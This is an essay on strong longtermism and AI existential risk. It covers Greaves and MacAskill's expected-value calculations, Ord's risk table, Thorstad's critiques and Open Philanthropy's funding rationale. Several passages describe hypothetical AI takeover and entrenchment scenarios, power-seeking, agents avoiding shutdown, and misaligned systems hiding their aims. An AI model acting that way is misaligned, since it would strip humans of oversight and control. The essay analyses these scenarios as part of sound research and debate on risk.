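# Strong longtermism as a reason to put AI existential risk first

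## The strong longtermist argument and its calculation for AI

Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and careful reasoning to find out how to do the most good with their money and time. Much of their work is ranking causes, such as antimalarial bednets, campaigns against cages on chicken farms and research on pandemics, by how much good an extra dollar would do in each.

*The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) defines strong longtermism as the view that what matters most about anything we do now is how it affects the far future. If this view is right, reducing existential risk should usually come before near-term causes such as malaria prevention and poverty relief. Existential risk is the probability of an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a comparably bad permanent loss of humanity's potential. Many longtermists regard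 artificial intelligence as the largest source of that risk this century, so the argument has become one of the main reasons for funding AI safety, which is technical research to make AI systems do what people intend, and AI governance, which concerns the rules and institutions that steer AI development.

An early form of the argument appeared in 2003, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that total utilitarians, who judge outcomes by the sum of everyone's welfare, should maximise the chance that humanity eventually settles space. Nick Beckstead's 2013 doctoral thesis started from somewhat broader assumptions and concluded that what matters most is doing what is best for humanity's long-term trajectory. Greaves and MacAskill wanted a more rigorous version that people could accept without being total utilitarians. They circulated a draft of *The Case for Strong Longtermism* in 2019, rewrote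 it in 2021, and published a version in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), an Oxford University Press volume that Greaves edited with Jacob Barrett and David Thorstad. The figures below come from the 2021 working paper and may differ from the chapter's.

### The claim and the benchmark

Greaves and MacAskill separate a claim about which options are best from a claim about what people ought to do. They spend most of their paper on the first, which they call axiological strong longtermism. It covers only the most important decisions people face today, such as how a society spends money that it could give to any cause. They argue that in those decisions, every option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future and delivers much larger benefits in the far future than in the near future. They define the far future as everything from about 100 years after the decision onwards.

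Both halves of the definition follow from one comparison. Suppose the best thing a society could do for the far future, without net harm in the meantime, is worth 10 units, and the best it could do for the near future is worth 1. An option that achieves at least 90% of the best available total is then worth at least 9 units. At most 1 of those can come from the near future, so at least 8 come from the far future. Greaves and MacAskill therefore have to show that some far-future option is worth many times as much as the best near-future option.

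In "The Case for Strong Longtermism", Greaves and MacAskill measure options by expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A one-in-ten chance of saving 50 lives, for example, has an expected value of five lives. They use antimalarial bednets as a rough upper limit on how much near-term good a donation can do. Based on figures from the charity evaluator GiveWell, they estimate that bednets save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. This estimate leaves out any long-run effects of bednets. They allow that some more speculative near-term project might do better, but they think even a large upward adjustment would change little.

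The far-future side of the calculation depends heavily on how many beings are still to come. Greaves and MacAskill take their scenarios from the researcher Toby Newberry. If humanity stays on Earth for 10,000 more centuries, with 10 billion lives per century, the total is 10¹⁴ future lives. Settling the Solar System raises it to 10²⁷, and settling the Milky Way to 10³⁶, or 10⁴⁵ if conscious digital minds are possible. These totals are so far apart that if someone gives even a 0.01% probability to biological humans filling the Milky Way, that adds 10³² expected lives, and their other probabilities hardly affect the average.

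For this reason Greaves and MacAskill say that any reasonable estimate of the expected number of future people is at least 10²⁴, which they call their main estimate. They also recognize the danger of letting tiny probabilities of science-fiction futures decide the argument, so they run it again on a low estimate of 10¹⁸ and a restricted estimate of 10¹⁴. The restricted estimate gives zero probability to both space settlement and digital minds, but still amounts to more than 10,000 future people for each person alive now. Some philosophers doubt that the expected number is so large. In *How to neglect the long term*, Wilkinson cites Thorstad's arguments that a billion more years of habitable Earth would not establish such a large number, but finds a reply by Richard Chappell persuasive.

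Greaves and MacAskill's argument depends on the assumption that welfare counts equally whenever it occurs. If future welfare is discounted by even 1% a year and the population stays constant, everything after the first century carries only a little over a third of the total weight, however long the future lasts. They note that almost all moral philosophers reject such discounting.

### Why the effects might last

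Even if the future is large, the argument fails if nobody can influence it. The effects of most actions become harder to predict with time, and the expected difference between two actions may shrink so fast that their effects in the first few decades matter most. Greaves and MacAskill call this the washing-out hypothesis and accept it for many everyday decisions.

They reply by looking for persistent states, which are conditions of the world that tend to last extremely long once the world has entered them. Suppose the world is in neither of two such states but may soon settle into one, and one is much better than the other. Anyone who can shift the odds between them now has a lasting effect, because the state persists. Extinction is the clearest example, since humanity would not evolve a second time. Survival is persistent in a weaker sense, because humanity could still die out early, but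 its expected future is long.

The paper's main example of persistent states other than extinction involves AI. Greaves and MacAskill describe two ways that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain, could lock in the course of civilisation.

In a takeover scenario, engineers build an AI system with roughly human ability, and it soon becomes superintelligent by repeatedly improving its own design. Most goals are easier to reach with more resources and fewer threats to one's survival. The system would therefore have a reason to seize power and eliminate or permanently suppress humans, and it would probably succeed.

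In an entrenchment scenario, people stay in charge, but they are the wrong people. An authoritarian country develops superintelligence first, with enough of a lead to dominate the world. Its leader uses AI police to prevent rebellion and an AI army to prevent a coup, then hands power to an AI successor with the same goals before dying. Earlier tyrannies ended partly because tyrants die, but software can copy itself indefinitely, so this one could last as long as civilisation does.

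The future could still be heavily populated in either scenario. A ruling AI might settle other star systems to pursue its goals and create an enormous workforce to help, and a dictator might want many followers. The workers might be AI systems, but Greaves and MacAskill think such beings could have moral status, in which case it would matter how well their lives went.

In the AI scenarios, the future population is large either way, and the question is how good its lives are. The AI case therefore avoids a well-known objection to arguments from extinction. Total utilitarians think extinction is terrible largely because so many happy people would never exist. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone, and people who never exist are not worse off. Someone who holds that view can care about the deaths of the last generation and still deny that the absence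 of later generations is a loss. The AI case does not avoid the objection on "narrow" person-affecting views, which hold that two futures containing different people can't be compared, but Greaves and MacAskill reject those views as implausible. Even someone who expects the future to contain more misery than happiness has a reason to improve it.

The advantage is smaller on the restricted estimate, though, because that estimate excludes digital minds. Without them, a takeover that eliminates humanity leaves no population whose lives could go better or worse, so how bad it is again depends on the value of people who never come to exist. Entrenchment still avoids the objection, as does a takeover that keeps humans alive but suppressed.

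### The $1 billion calculation

Greaves and MacAskill begin with the chance of an AI-driven catastrophe at least as bad as extinction. They say that even a highly conservative assessment would put it at 0.1% or more over the coming century. They then estimate that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would avert the catastrophe in at least 1% of the cases where it would otherwise happen. Multiplying the two gives the absolute reduction in risk:

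0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001, or 0.001% per $1 billion.

There are ten million lots of $100 in $1 billion. If each does an equal share of the work, $100 reduces the risk by 10⁻¹², or one in a trillion. Multiplied by the number of future beings, that is worth a trillion lives on the main estimate, a million on the low estimate and 100 on the restricted one. (The multiplication treats the catastrophe as equal to losing all those lives. Someone with a person-affecting view would need a different sum, about how much worse the lives would be, and Greaves and MacAskill do not run it.)

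They make the same calculation for two other dangers. For asteroids at least 10 km across, they start from a 1 in 150 million chance of a collision in the next 100 years. They assume a collision would have a 1% chance of causing extinction, that detecting the asteroid beforehand would cut that risk by a twentieth, and that finding all the remaining asteroids of this size would cost up to $1.2 billion. For pandemics, they start from a 1 in 22,000 chance of extinction over the century and assume that spending $250 billion on health systems would cut that risk by a hundredth.

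| Expected lives saved per $100 | Main estimate (10²⁴) | Low estimate (10¹⁸) | Restricted estimate (10¹⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety and governance | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Pandemic preparedness | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Further asteroid detection | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Bednets (near-future lives only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

On the main and low estimates, asteroid detection, pandemic spending and AI safety all beat bednets, and the exact inputs for AI hardly matter to strong longtermism itself. On the restricted estimate, only AI safety beats them. Asteroid detection falls short by a factor of about 800. Pandemic spending falls just short, and slightly more favorable inputs would put it ahead, because the $250 billion is at the top of the expected range of costs and buys general health care improvements instead of measures aimed at the worst pathogens. Even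 then, it would not be enough for strong longtermism, which requires far-future benefits many times larger than the best near-future ones. NASA's Spaceguard Survey also falls short of that requirement, since its $71 million did only about twice as well as bednets on the restricted estimate. The survey had already tracked over 90% of near-Earth asteroids at least 1 km across by 2012, so that opportunity is no longer available.

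Greaves and MacAskill say that their thesis holds even on the restricted estimate. AI is the only one of their worked examples that supports this, and it has the least evidence behind it. Doubts about AI risk therefore matter to people outside AI research. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) states that challenges to the leading arguments for AI catastrophe may weaken the wider case for longtermism and make poverty, global health and climate change relatively more attractive as causes.

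### How far the inputs can be trusted

Greaves and MacAskill concede that they have no firm data on how much good a dollar spent on AI safety does. Of their two inputs, the 0.1% risk estimate is better supported, because they can cite surveys. In one, 352 AI researchers gave a median of 5% for the existential risk from human-level machine intelligence, and participants at a conference on global catastrophic risks also gave a median of 5%. Opinion surveys are poor evidence about an unprecedented event, but the paper's figure is fifty times lower than those medians and a hundred times lower than the one in ten that Toby Ord gives in *The Precipice*.

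The 1% has no comparable support. It is a judgement about what $1 billion could do and is not derived from any past project. The 2019 draft simply assumed that $1 billion could cut the risk by 0.001%. The 2021 version reaches the same 0.001% from two factors, which is still an assumption but is easier to inspect.

Still, on the restricted estimate AI work beats bednets by a factor of 4,000, so the product of the two inputs could be 4,000 times smaller before AI work only matched bednets. Greaves and MacAskill describe a set of inputs on which AI work would save fewer lives than bednets. With 10¹⁴ future people, a 0.001% chance of catastrophe, and $1 billion removing only 0.001% of that risk, AI work saves 0.001 lives per $100. They call this combination unreasonable, but add that the matter is contentious.

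Taken together, those inputs look too pessimistic. But a sceptic can drop the cut in the probability of catastrophe, which goes against the surveys, and still cut effectiveness from 1% to 0.001%. On the restricted estimate, that alone reduces the result from 100 lives per $100 to 0.1. This is four times the bednet benchmark, a weak basis for reordering the world's priorities. On the low estimate, the same cut still leaves 1,000 lives per $100. How much we need to know about the effectiveness of AI safety work therefore depends on whether we give any weight to space settlement or digital minds.

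The 1% also has to be a net figure, after subtracting any harm the spending does. Greaves and MacAskill think it would be too pessimistic to insist that AI safety funding is no more likely to succeed than to backfire. They also consider a more unsettling comparison, with would-be longtermists in the Middle Ages, who might have backed the violent spread of Christianity because the benefits of science had never occurred to them. They answer that people can only act on the possibilities they can see, with some allowance for those they can't. That seems right as a rule for making decisions, but it does little to show that the figure would stay near 1% after making that allowance for AI safety spending.

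The calculation also depends on how little was being spent in 2021. Greaves and MacAskill wrote that year that Open Philanthropy, then the only major foundation focused on these issues, spent under $30 million a year on them. They say in a footnote that neglectedness is crucial to their argument, and that they are not sure strong longtermism would still be true if the world already spent 10% of its income on the best long-term projects. Funding for AI safety has grown since, and the first $1 billion presumably buys the best opportunities. A commenter in the forum discussion *Prioritizing x risks may require caring about future people* guessed that the returns on extra donations are 10 to 100 times lower than on the first billion. A 100-fold reduction in the restricted 2021 estimate leaves 1 life per $100, which is still 40 times the benchmark. Diminishing returns of that size do not change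 the ranking by themselves, but they would if effectiveness were also far below 1%.

Greaves and Christian Tarsney later argued in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* that the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of longtermism. They reached no firm conclusion on whether a more expansive form is true.

### The charge that the numbers can defund anything

Vaden Masrani's *Against longtermism* (2020) criticizes Greaves and MacAskill's 2019 draft for putting GiveWell's probabilities, which come from careful measurement, into the same equation as AI probabilities that are not based on data, and then comparing the answers. It argues that without data to constrain them, longtermists can always pick a future large enough to outweigh any charity's results. Someone could even invent "super x-risks" with still larger stakes and use them to justify taking funding from existential risk work.

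Masrani is right that the two kinds of number differ, and that no part of the AI calculation can be checked the way GiveWell can check bednets. The stronger claim, that the method can justify any answer, fits the paper less well, because on the restricted estimate the method rejects two of the three examples. Masrani also notes that the draft's imaginary donor, who has $10,000 to give, could have stayed with malaria if the assumed number of future people were ten trillion instead of a quadrillion. That is true in the world government example, where the benefit falls from 100 lives to 1, against about 3 from malaria prevention. In the AI example the benefit falls from 100,000 lives to 1,000, which is still far more than malaria prevention achieves.

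Masrani also argues that people should favour the present because tomorrow may never come. But the chance that humanity dies out early is a reason to lower the expected number of future people, not to value their welfare less if they do exist.

Greaves and MacAskill do not mention Masrani in the 2021 paper, but they answer this type of objection in general terms. They have some sympathy with it, but reply that a set of probabilities can be unreasonable even when nobody has a watertight argument against it, and that the probabilities on which strong longtermism fails are unreasonable in this way. They reply similarly to people who think it wrong to use single numbers here and would use a range of probabilities instead. They think no reasonable range would include values that put AI work at 0.001 lives per $100, though they find this less clear than the claim about single numbers. For a reader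 who doubts the 1%, both replies rest on their confidence in their own judgement.

They also have a reply that does not depend on any of the figures. Suppose that, on present knowledge, no project aimed at the far future beats bednets, but that enough research would very probably identify at least one that does. A society could then fund that research. If later governments and donors acted on the findings, the research could have far larger expected benefits for the far future than bednets have for the near future. A society could also invest the money and wait for a good opportunity. To defeat strong longtermism on grounds of intractability, a critic would have to show that nothing available now makes a noticeable difference to the far future, and that nothing ever will.

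This reply makes strong longtermism harder to refute by making it depend less on the case for AI. A donor persuaded only by this reply has reason to fund research into which causes to prioritize, or to save money for later, but doesn't yet have reason to think that AI safety will turn out to be the top priority.

### Tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs

Some people accept the argument's numbers but object to how it uses them. Suppose you can either save a thousand lives for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble has a thousand times the expected value, but it will almost certainly save no one. Philosophers call a decision theory fanatical if it implies that people should take such gambles however small the probability, as long as the prize is large enough. Greaves and MacAskill regard this as one of the most plausible ways their argument might fail.

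Greaves and MacAskill give two answers. The first is that the alternatives to fanaticism also have strange results, as Beckstead and the philosopher Teruji Thomas showed in 2020 with a chain of gambles. The chain starts with a guaranteed good outcome. Each later gamble has a slightly lower chance of winning and a much better prize, and the last is a minute chance of something enormous. Anyone who prefers the first gamble to the last must, if their preferences are consistent, refuse one of the steps between. At that step, no increase in the prize, however large, makes up for a tiny drop in the odds. Greaves and MacAskill draw only a tentative conclusion, since research on non-fanatical theories had barely begun.

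The other answer is that the probabilities are not so tiny. On their figures, spending $1 billion has a one-in-100,000 chance of averting an AI catastrophe. People aren't considered fanatical for wearing helmets and seat belts to guard against risks of about one in a million, which is the risk of cycling 35 miles or driving 500.

That comparison uses the same unsupported 1%. If $1 billion removes only 0.001% of the risk, the chance of success drops to one in 100 million. On the main estimate, AI work would still beat bednets by a huge margin, but it would be the kind of long shot the objection is about. So if AI work is this ineffective, large estimates of the future keep it ahead of bednets only for people willing to take long shots.

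The size of the donation also matters. On the paper's figures, someone who gives $10,000 has about a one-in-ten-billion chance of preventing an AI catastrophe. Greaves and MacAskill admit that people take few ordinary precautions at odds like that. The nearest example they find is wearing a seat belt on a one-mile drive, at about one in a billion. They suspect that our intuitions about such small probabilities are unreliable, but they allow that the worry about acting on them may hold for individuals even if it fails for society as a whole. A reader who shares this worry could consistently want a government to spend $1 billion on AI safety and still donate their own money for bednets.

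## Toby Ord's The Precipice and its one-in-ten estimate

Greaves and MacAskill used a deliberately cautious figure of 0.1% for the risk from AI. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gave a much higher one, 1 in 10, in *The Precipice* (2020), a book for general readers. Ord knew the case for near-term causes well, having worked on global poverty, founded a society whose members pledge money to effective charities, and helped to start effective altruism.

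### What the book argues

In a Future of Life Institute podcast interview about *The Precipice* (2020), Ord reasons that because humans have survived about 2,000 centuries of natural dangers, those dangers can't carry much more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction per century. Nuclear weapons ended that period of low risk. Since then, Ord argues, humanity's power has kept growing while its wisdom has barely grown. He compares humanity to an adolescent a fifth of the way through life, strong enough to get into serious trouble and unable to think past the next eight hours. He calls the period that began with nuclear weapons the Precipice and expects it to last a few centuries at most, because humanity will either bring the risk down or destroy itself.

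Much of Ord's moral argument is longtermist, since extinction would destroy everything humanity could still become. But he also appeals to the past and to the people alive now, who would suffer the catastrophe. In the chapter *Existential risk*, Ord (2020) treats extinction as a betrayal of earlier generations, and carelessness about it as a vice of a whole civilisation. In the appendix *Population ethics and existential risk*, Ord (2020) challenges the person-affecting view and concludes that preventing extinction is imperative even though some theories are indifferent to it.

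These further reasons let people who reject strong longtermism agree with the book. But they can't replace the size of the future in Greaves and MacAskill's calculation, because a duty to our ancestors doesn't grow in proportion to the number of people who could live in the future. Someone moved only by duties to the past and present has good reason to spend money on preventing catastrophe, but still has to weigh that spending against malaria prevention without appealing to the size of the future.

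### The risk table

Ord gives his best guesses at the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years. He counts extinction, a collapse without recovery and a permanent dystopia as existential catastrophes.

| Source of risk | Chance of existential catastrophe within 100 years |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen risks from human activity | 1 in 30 |
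| Other risks from human activity, such as dystopias and nanotechnology | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Environmental damage other than climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| All natural risks | 1 in 10,000 |
| All risks together | 1 in 6 |

Ord reaches his one-in-ten estimate for AI by multiplying two probabilities. He gives a 50% chance that researchers build AI at least as capable as humans by 2120, and a 20% chance that humanity permanently loses control of its future if they do.

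For the first part, Ord draws on surveys of AI researchers. In one survey, a group of researchers gave AI an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. Another group, asked about all occupations instead of all tasks, put the date at 2138.

Ord bases the second part on an argument about how such a system might work. When he was writing, a leading approach was to train an agent by rewarding it, and nobody knows how to write human values into a reward. An intelligent agent with the wrong reward would resist attempts to change it, and would have the same motive for seizing power as the AI in Greaves and MacAskill's takeover scenario.

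On these numbers, AI is three times as dangerous as engineered pandemics and a hundred times as dangerous as nuclear war. Removing 1% of the AI risk would lower the century's total risk by about a tenth of a percentage point, about as much as removing all of the risk from nuclear war. But *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* points out that the table shows only the size of each risk, not how hard it is to reduce or how many people already work on it. The essay also notes that Ord's estimate for unforeseen risks is high, which might favour broad work such as improving institutions over work on any single danger.

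### How firm is one in ten?

Ord presents the figures as rounded personal judgements and warns that each "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". For AI, that means roughly 3% to 30%. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* argues that even this margin is too narrow for such a speculative subject. It also notes that Ord concentrates on a system that seizes control but mentions a slow handover of power to AI and deliberate misuse as well, without making clear whether the 10% includes them.

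One critic of the book got a much lower figure by splitting the AI risk into four steps. The critic agreed with Ord that human-level AI was about as likely as not within a century, but doubted the other three steps. The critic argued that intelligence alone does not bring power, since Stalin and Hitler rose by taking over existing organisations and winning people's loyalty. The critic added that an AI need not be a relentless maximiser, since humans often settle for good enough, and that an AI that did take over might later change its goals. Giving each of these three steps a 10% chance makes the total 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 2,000, which is 200 times lower than Ord's estimate.

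The best reply concerns the middle steps. If social skill matters more than intelligence for gaining power, future AI may be superhuman at social skill too. The person who made this reply first filled in the same four steps and got about 1%, then got 8% after allowing for many AI systems with a shared motive acting together instead of one acting alone. That one change removed most of the disagreement with Ord, so long chains of multiplied guesses deserve suspicion when they give very low answers as well as high ones.

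The critic's numbers also do little to weaken the case for ranking AI first. They put the risk from engineered pandemics at 2 in a million and the risk from AI at 1 in 2,000, which makes AI 250 times as dangerous, a far wider gap than in Ord's table. The AI figure is half the 0.1% that Greaves and MacAskill assumed, so anyone who accepts the rest of their calculation would halve the result, and AI work would still be far ahead of bednets.

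### Language models, agents and later revisions

Ord wrote *The Precipice* when the most advanced systems were game-playing agents that learned to beat any opponent. By February 2024, when he gave his talk *The Precipice Revisited*, language models had taken their place. He called it "a big deal" that these are not inherently agents, because the scenario in his book no longer applied directly. They had also been trained on a vast amount of human writing about right and wrong, so the problem had shifted from teaching them what people value to "making them care". Ord thought their abilities might level off near the human range, since humans wrote the text they learn from.

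But Ord also saw a race among the largest technology companies, which he feared would push developers into riskier releases. Governments, however, had begun to take the danger seriously. He called the overall picture mixed and said none of his rounded estimates had changed much.

Thorstad puts more weight on what language models understand. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, he disputes the inference from "power is useful for most goals" to "AI systems will take power from humanity". He says money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other things too. The argument for catastrophe therefore depends on AI agents caring so little about people that they would accept humanity's permanent disempowerment to achieve their goals.

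Thorstad finds the evidence for such agents weak. Researchers have shown that training can give an agent the wrong goal. One agent, rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, put a bucket over its head. But these are small errors in simple systems. Thorstad also asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

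Thorstad also examines a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021. It covers every way of shuffling an agent's rewards among the possible outcomes. In at least half of the shuffles, the best action is one that keeps more options open, so at least half of these versions of the agent would avoid being shut down. Thorstad answers that training does not assign values by shuffling. He prefers helping an old lady across the road to robbing her, and that is not a matter of luck just because a shuffled version of him would prefer the opposite.

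The point about the theorem seems right to me as a matter of logic, but the conversation with GPT-4o proves little.

A system can know the right answer without acting on it, as Ord worried in 2024, and Thorstad himself notes that a badly misaligned system would have reason to hide its aims. There is also pressure to build such systems before anyone knows how to make them safe. Dung argues in *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* that if AI capable of disempowering humanity is possible, someone will build it because of incentives and failures of coordination.

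Thorstad concludes that the leading arguments fail to establish their claim, which is weaker than saying the risk is tiny. Lowering Ord's 1 in 10 to Greaves and MacAskill's 0.1% through the second factor alone would require cutting the 20% to 0.2%. Unproven arguments are a reason to lower the 20%, but hardly by that much.

Developers have since turned language models into agents that carry out long tasks, as Ord had expected, so part of what reassured him in 2024 no longer applies. In July 2026 he told the interviewer Rob Wiblin that his median date for transformative AI was 2038. He defines transformative AI as systems that are capable of taking over the world and that at least double the pace of scientific progress. He thought self-improving AI would probably not cause an intelligence explosion, but he considered one a credible possibility, and he could not rule out transformative AI within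 nine months.

A median of 2038 implies that the first factor in his estimate, the chance of such AI by 2120, is now well above 50%. If the 20% had stayed the same, the product would be closer to 1 in 5 than 1 in 10. Ord has not given this figure, which is inferred from the dates, and he may well have changed the 20% too.

Ord's advice has changed more clearly. In 2020 he told the Future of Life Institute that slowing technology down was extremely difficult and that he didn't recommend trying. In 2026 he favoured a moratorium on superintelligence that would last until society found a compelling case for lifting it.

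### Why high risk is not enough

Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* shows that a higher risk is not always more valuable to reduce, although it seems obvious that it would be. An earlier version, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad 2022), credits the basic model to Ord and Thomas Adamczewski.

Suppose every century of human life has the same value, *v*, and the same risk of extinction, *r*, set at Ord's 1 in 6. Suppose also that a project removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk, say 1%, without changing the risk in later centuries. The project then saves humanity in 1 case out of 600. In that case, people get the rest of this century's value and an average of five more centuries before extinction, for a total of 6*v*. The project's expected value is therefore 6*v*/600, or 0.01*v*.

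In general, the project is worth *f* × *v*, which does not depend on the risk, *r*. A higher risk gives the project more to remove, but it shortens the future that the project saves by the same proportion. Even eliminating this century's risk would be worth only *v*, the value of one century.

The answer changes if the risk drops to 1 in 10,000 per century from the next century on. Humanity can then expect about 10,000 centuries if it survives this one, and the same 1% cut is worth 10,000*v* divided by 600, or about 17*v*. The time of perils hypothesis is that risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity gets through the next few centuries.

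Both the length of the dangerous period and the risk afterwards matter a great deal. Thorstad's formula gives these values for a 1% cut when the risk is 1 in 6 during the time of perils:

| Risk per century afterwards | Perils last 1 century | 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.17*v* | 0.14*v* | 0.04*v* | 0.01*v* |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.7*v* | 1.4*v* | 0.33*v* | 0.01*v* |
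| 1 in 10,000 | 17*v* | 14*v* | 3.2*v* | 0.01*v* |

Thorstad tries other ways to reach the high value. If each century is better than the last by a constant amount, the 1% cut under permanent risk is worth 0.06*v*. If value grows with the square of time, the cut is worth 0.66*v*. If value grows with the cube of time, it is worth about 11*v*, but Thorstad doubts such growth because people would have to start settling space soon and keep expanding in every direction. Cutting the risk by 1% in every future century is worth only 0.06*v*.

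Greaves and MacAskill's calculation also depends on existential risk falling well below 1 in 6 per century. Their restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ future lives is equivalent to 10,000 centuries with 10 billion lives in each. If the risk stayed at 1 in 6 per century, there would be an average of 60 billion lives to save, counting this century's. At their rate of risk reduction, $100 spent on AI would then save 0.06 lives instead of 100, a little over twice the bednet benchmark.

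A pessimist about AI could answer that the 0.1% estimate is too low. If the risk is instead Ord's 1 in 10, and $1 billion still cuts it by 1%, $100 would save six lives, which is 240 times the benchmark. So AI work can look excellent even without a time of perils. But one of those six lives falls within this century and only five come later, so the far future adds far too little value to settle the matter. It would settle the matter, as the full longtermist case claims, only if the risk fell.

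(The model treats every existential catastrophe as extinction, so it does not directly cover a lasting tyranny set up with AI. But anyone who expects such a tyranny to last for thousands of centuries already believes that a civilisation can keep its risks very low.)

### Ways out of the time of perils

Ord hopes for what he calls existential security, a state of the world in which existential risk is low and stays low. In the 2024 talk, he said that to get there people first have to deal with the dangers they already face, and then build the norms, treaties and institutions that keep new ones under control. He thought substantial progress was possible within decades.

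Ord is surely right that a risk of 1 in 6 per century can't go on for long, since humanity would have only a 16% chance of surviving ten centuries of it. So humanity can have a long future only if the risk falls, but that is no reason to expect it to fall before humanity goes extinct.

Thorstad asks how the risk would fall. More unity among nations would help, because each government now has reason to care mainly about its own people. But several countries already have at least 5% of the world's population, so he reckons that uniting them would multiply the importance they give to existential risk by no more than 20. Even if the risk fell by the same factor, it would go from 1 in 6 to 1 in 120. The 17*v* result requires a risk of 1 in 10,000, which is Ord's figure for natural risks alone, so people would have to eliminate nearly all the danger they create themselves.

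Thorstad thinks an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner does better. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they should spend a growing share of their income on safety. His main doubt is that consumption causes the risk in this model, whereas the dangers that worry Ord come from technology. The result also depends on societies allocating their resources optimally, and pessimists complain that societies neglect existential risk. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but "a few stubborn Martian colonists" would hardly stop a superintelligence that controlled the Earth.

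Rethink Priorities' *Charting the precipice* describes a version of the hypothesis, seemingly influential among people worried about AI, in which developing and properly using aligned AI is the main way to reduce the risk. Bostrom, for instance, has suggested that AI might put civilisation under a single authority able to manage every other danger. If this is right, AI is both the largest risk and the remedy, which is a good reason to think this century matters more than later ones.

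Thorstad leaves this argument aside in *High risk, low reward* because it raises too many questions about AI for one paper. That is a large gap, since most AI safety donors may rely on this version. But for the argument to work, AI would have to keep all other dangers in check for thousands of centuries without becoming one itself. A single authority with that much control also looks like the entrenched regime that Greaves and MacAskill fear. And anyone who doubts that AI will become powerful enough to take over the world has equal reason to doubt that it could make the world safe.

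Ord's moratorium would close off this route while it lasted, and leave the work to institutions and moral norms. As an example of how norms can do it, he told Wiblin that a century ago many intellectuals expected people to use genetic engineering to improve the human race once they knew how. People now have much of that ability, but hardly anyone uses it, because they came to think it was wrong. Thorstad finds this sort of detail missing from the book, though one norm that has held for some decades is weak evidence for a risk of 1 in 10,000 per century.

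Donors don't need to be sure that the risk will fall. If they give a 10% chance to the most favourable case in the table and otherwise expect permanent risk, a 1% cut is still worth about 1.7*v*, more than a hundred times its value under permanent risk alone. The break-even probability is about 1 in 1,700. Below that, the chance of a safe future adds less to the value of the cut than the 0.01*v* it would have under permanent risk. A commenter in the forum discussion *Extinction risk and longtermism* complains that Thorstad and other critics pay too little attention to uncertainty about whether the risk will fall. Thorstad has accepted that even a one-in-a-million chance of a strong enough time of perils can yield astronomical value on many assumptions. He sees his argument as one of several that each reduce the total by some orders of magnitude.

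## How Open Philanthropy and other effective altruist funders used the argument

Open Philanthropy, a foundation that mainly gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, became the largest funder of AI safety. On May 6, 2016, it published a post by its co-founder Holden Karnofsky that made AI risk a major priority for the year. Greaves and MacAskill circulated the first draft of their paper three years later, so it can't have led to the decision, although older arguments by Bostrom and Beckstead may have.

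### Karnofsky's case in 2016

Open Philanthropy chose causes by three criteria: importance, neglectedness, and tractability (how much good extra work could do). Karnofsky applied all three to AI in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

The case for importance depended on transformative AI, which Karnofsky (2016) defined in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* as AI that causes a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. His definition is broader than Ord's, since such AI need not be able to take over the world. Karnofsky put the chance that it would arrive within 20 years at 10% or more, and was more confident that the chance was at least 1%. He worried that authoritarians or terrorists would misuse it, and that systems with badly specified goals would cause a global accident. He didn't think such an accident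 very likely, because he expected people to take precautions.

Karnofsky judged the stakes far higher than in any US policy cause Open Philanthropy had looked at, high enough to more than make up for a chance as low as 10%. He called AI an outlier in importance, though a note to *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* adds that a few other causes were about as important and none was more so.

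On neglectedness, he found plenty of AI researchers but few who worked on the risks, and only one other large private funder, Elon Musk. Tractability had long been his biggest reservation, because transformative AI might be more than a century away, in which case early work could easily be futile. He changed his mind partly because he learned from conversations with researchers that there were technical problems people could already work on, and partly because he thought foundations were good at helping young fields grow. His team asked 35 AI researchers for conversations and held 25. They met fewer strong sceptics than expected, but a few prominent people they thought might be sceptical declined to talk.

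Neither the post nor its four notes mentions future generations. Karnofsky comes closest when he says that misuse could have "long-lasting or even permanent effects on the world as a whole". Someone who cares only about people alive today could accept his whole argument. He knew the longtermist argument, since he had written a few years earlier that most of the people Open Philanthropy could help did not exist yet. But even in 2018 his intuitions leaned against giving great weight to happy lives that would otherwise never exist.

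He also compared AI with US policy work, not with malaria prevention, and he gave no estimate of lives saved per dollar. His case therefore supports making AI one of a large foundation's priorities. He did not try to show that AI should come before bednets, the ranking that strong longtermism is supposed to justify.

### Buckets instead of a single ranking

Open Philanthropy decided not to make that ranking. In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), Karnofsky defined a worldview as a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours a certain kind of giving. He proposed putting substantial money behind each worldview that Open Philanthropy found highly plausible.

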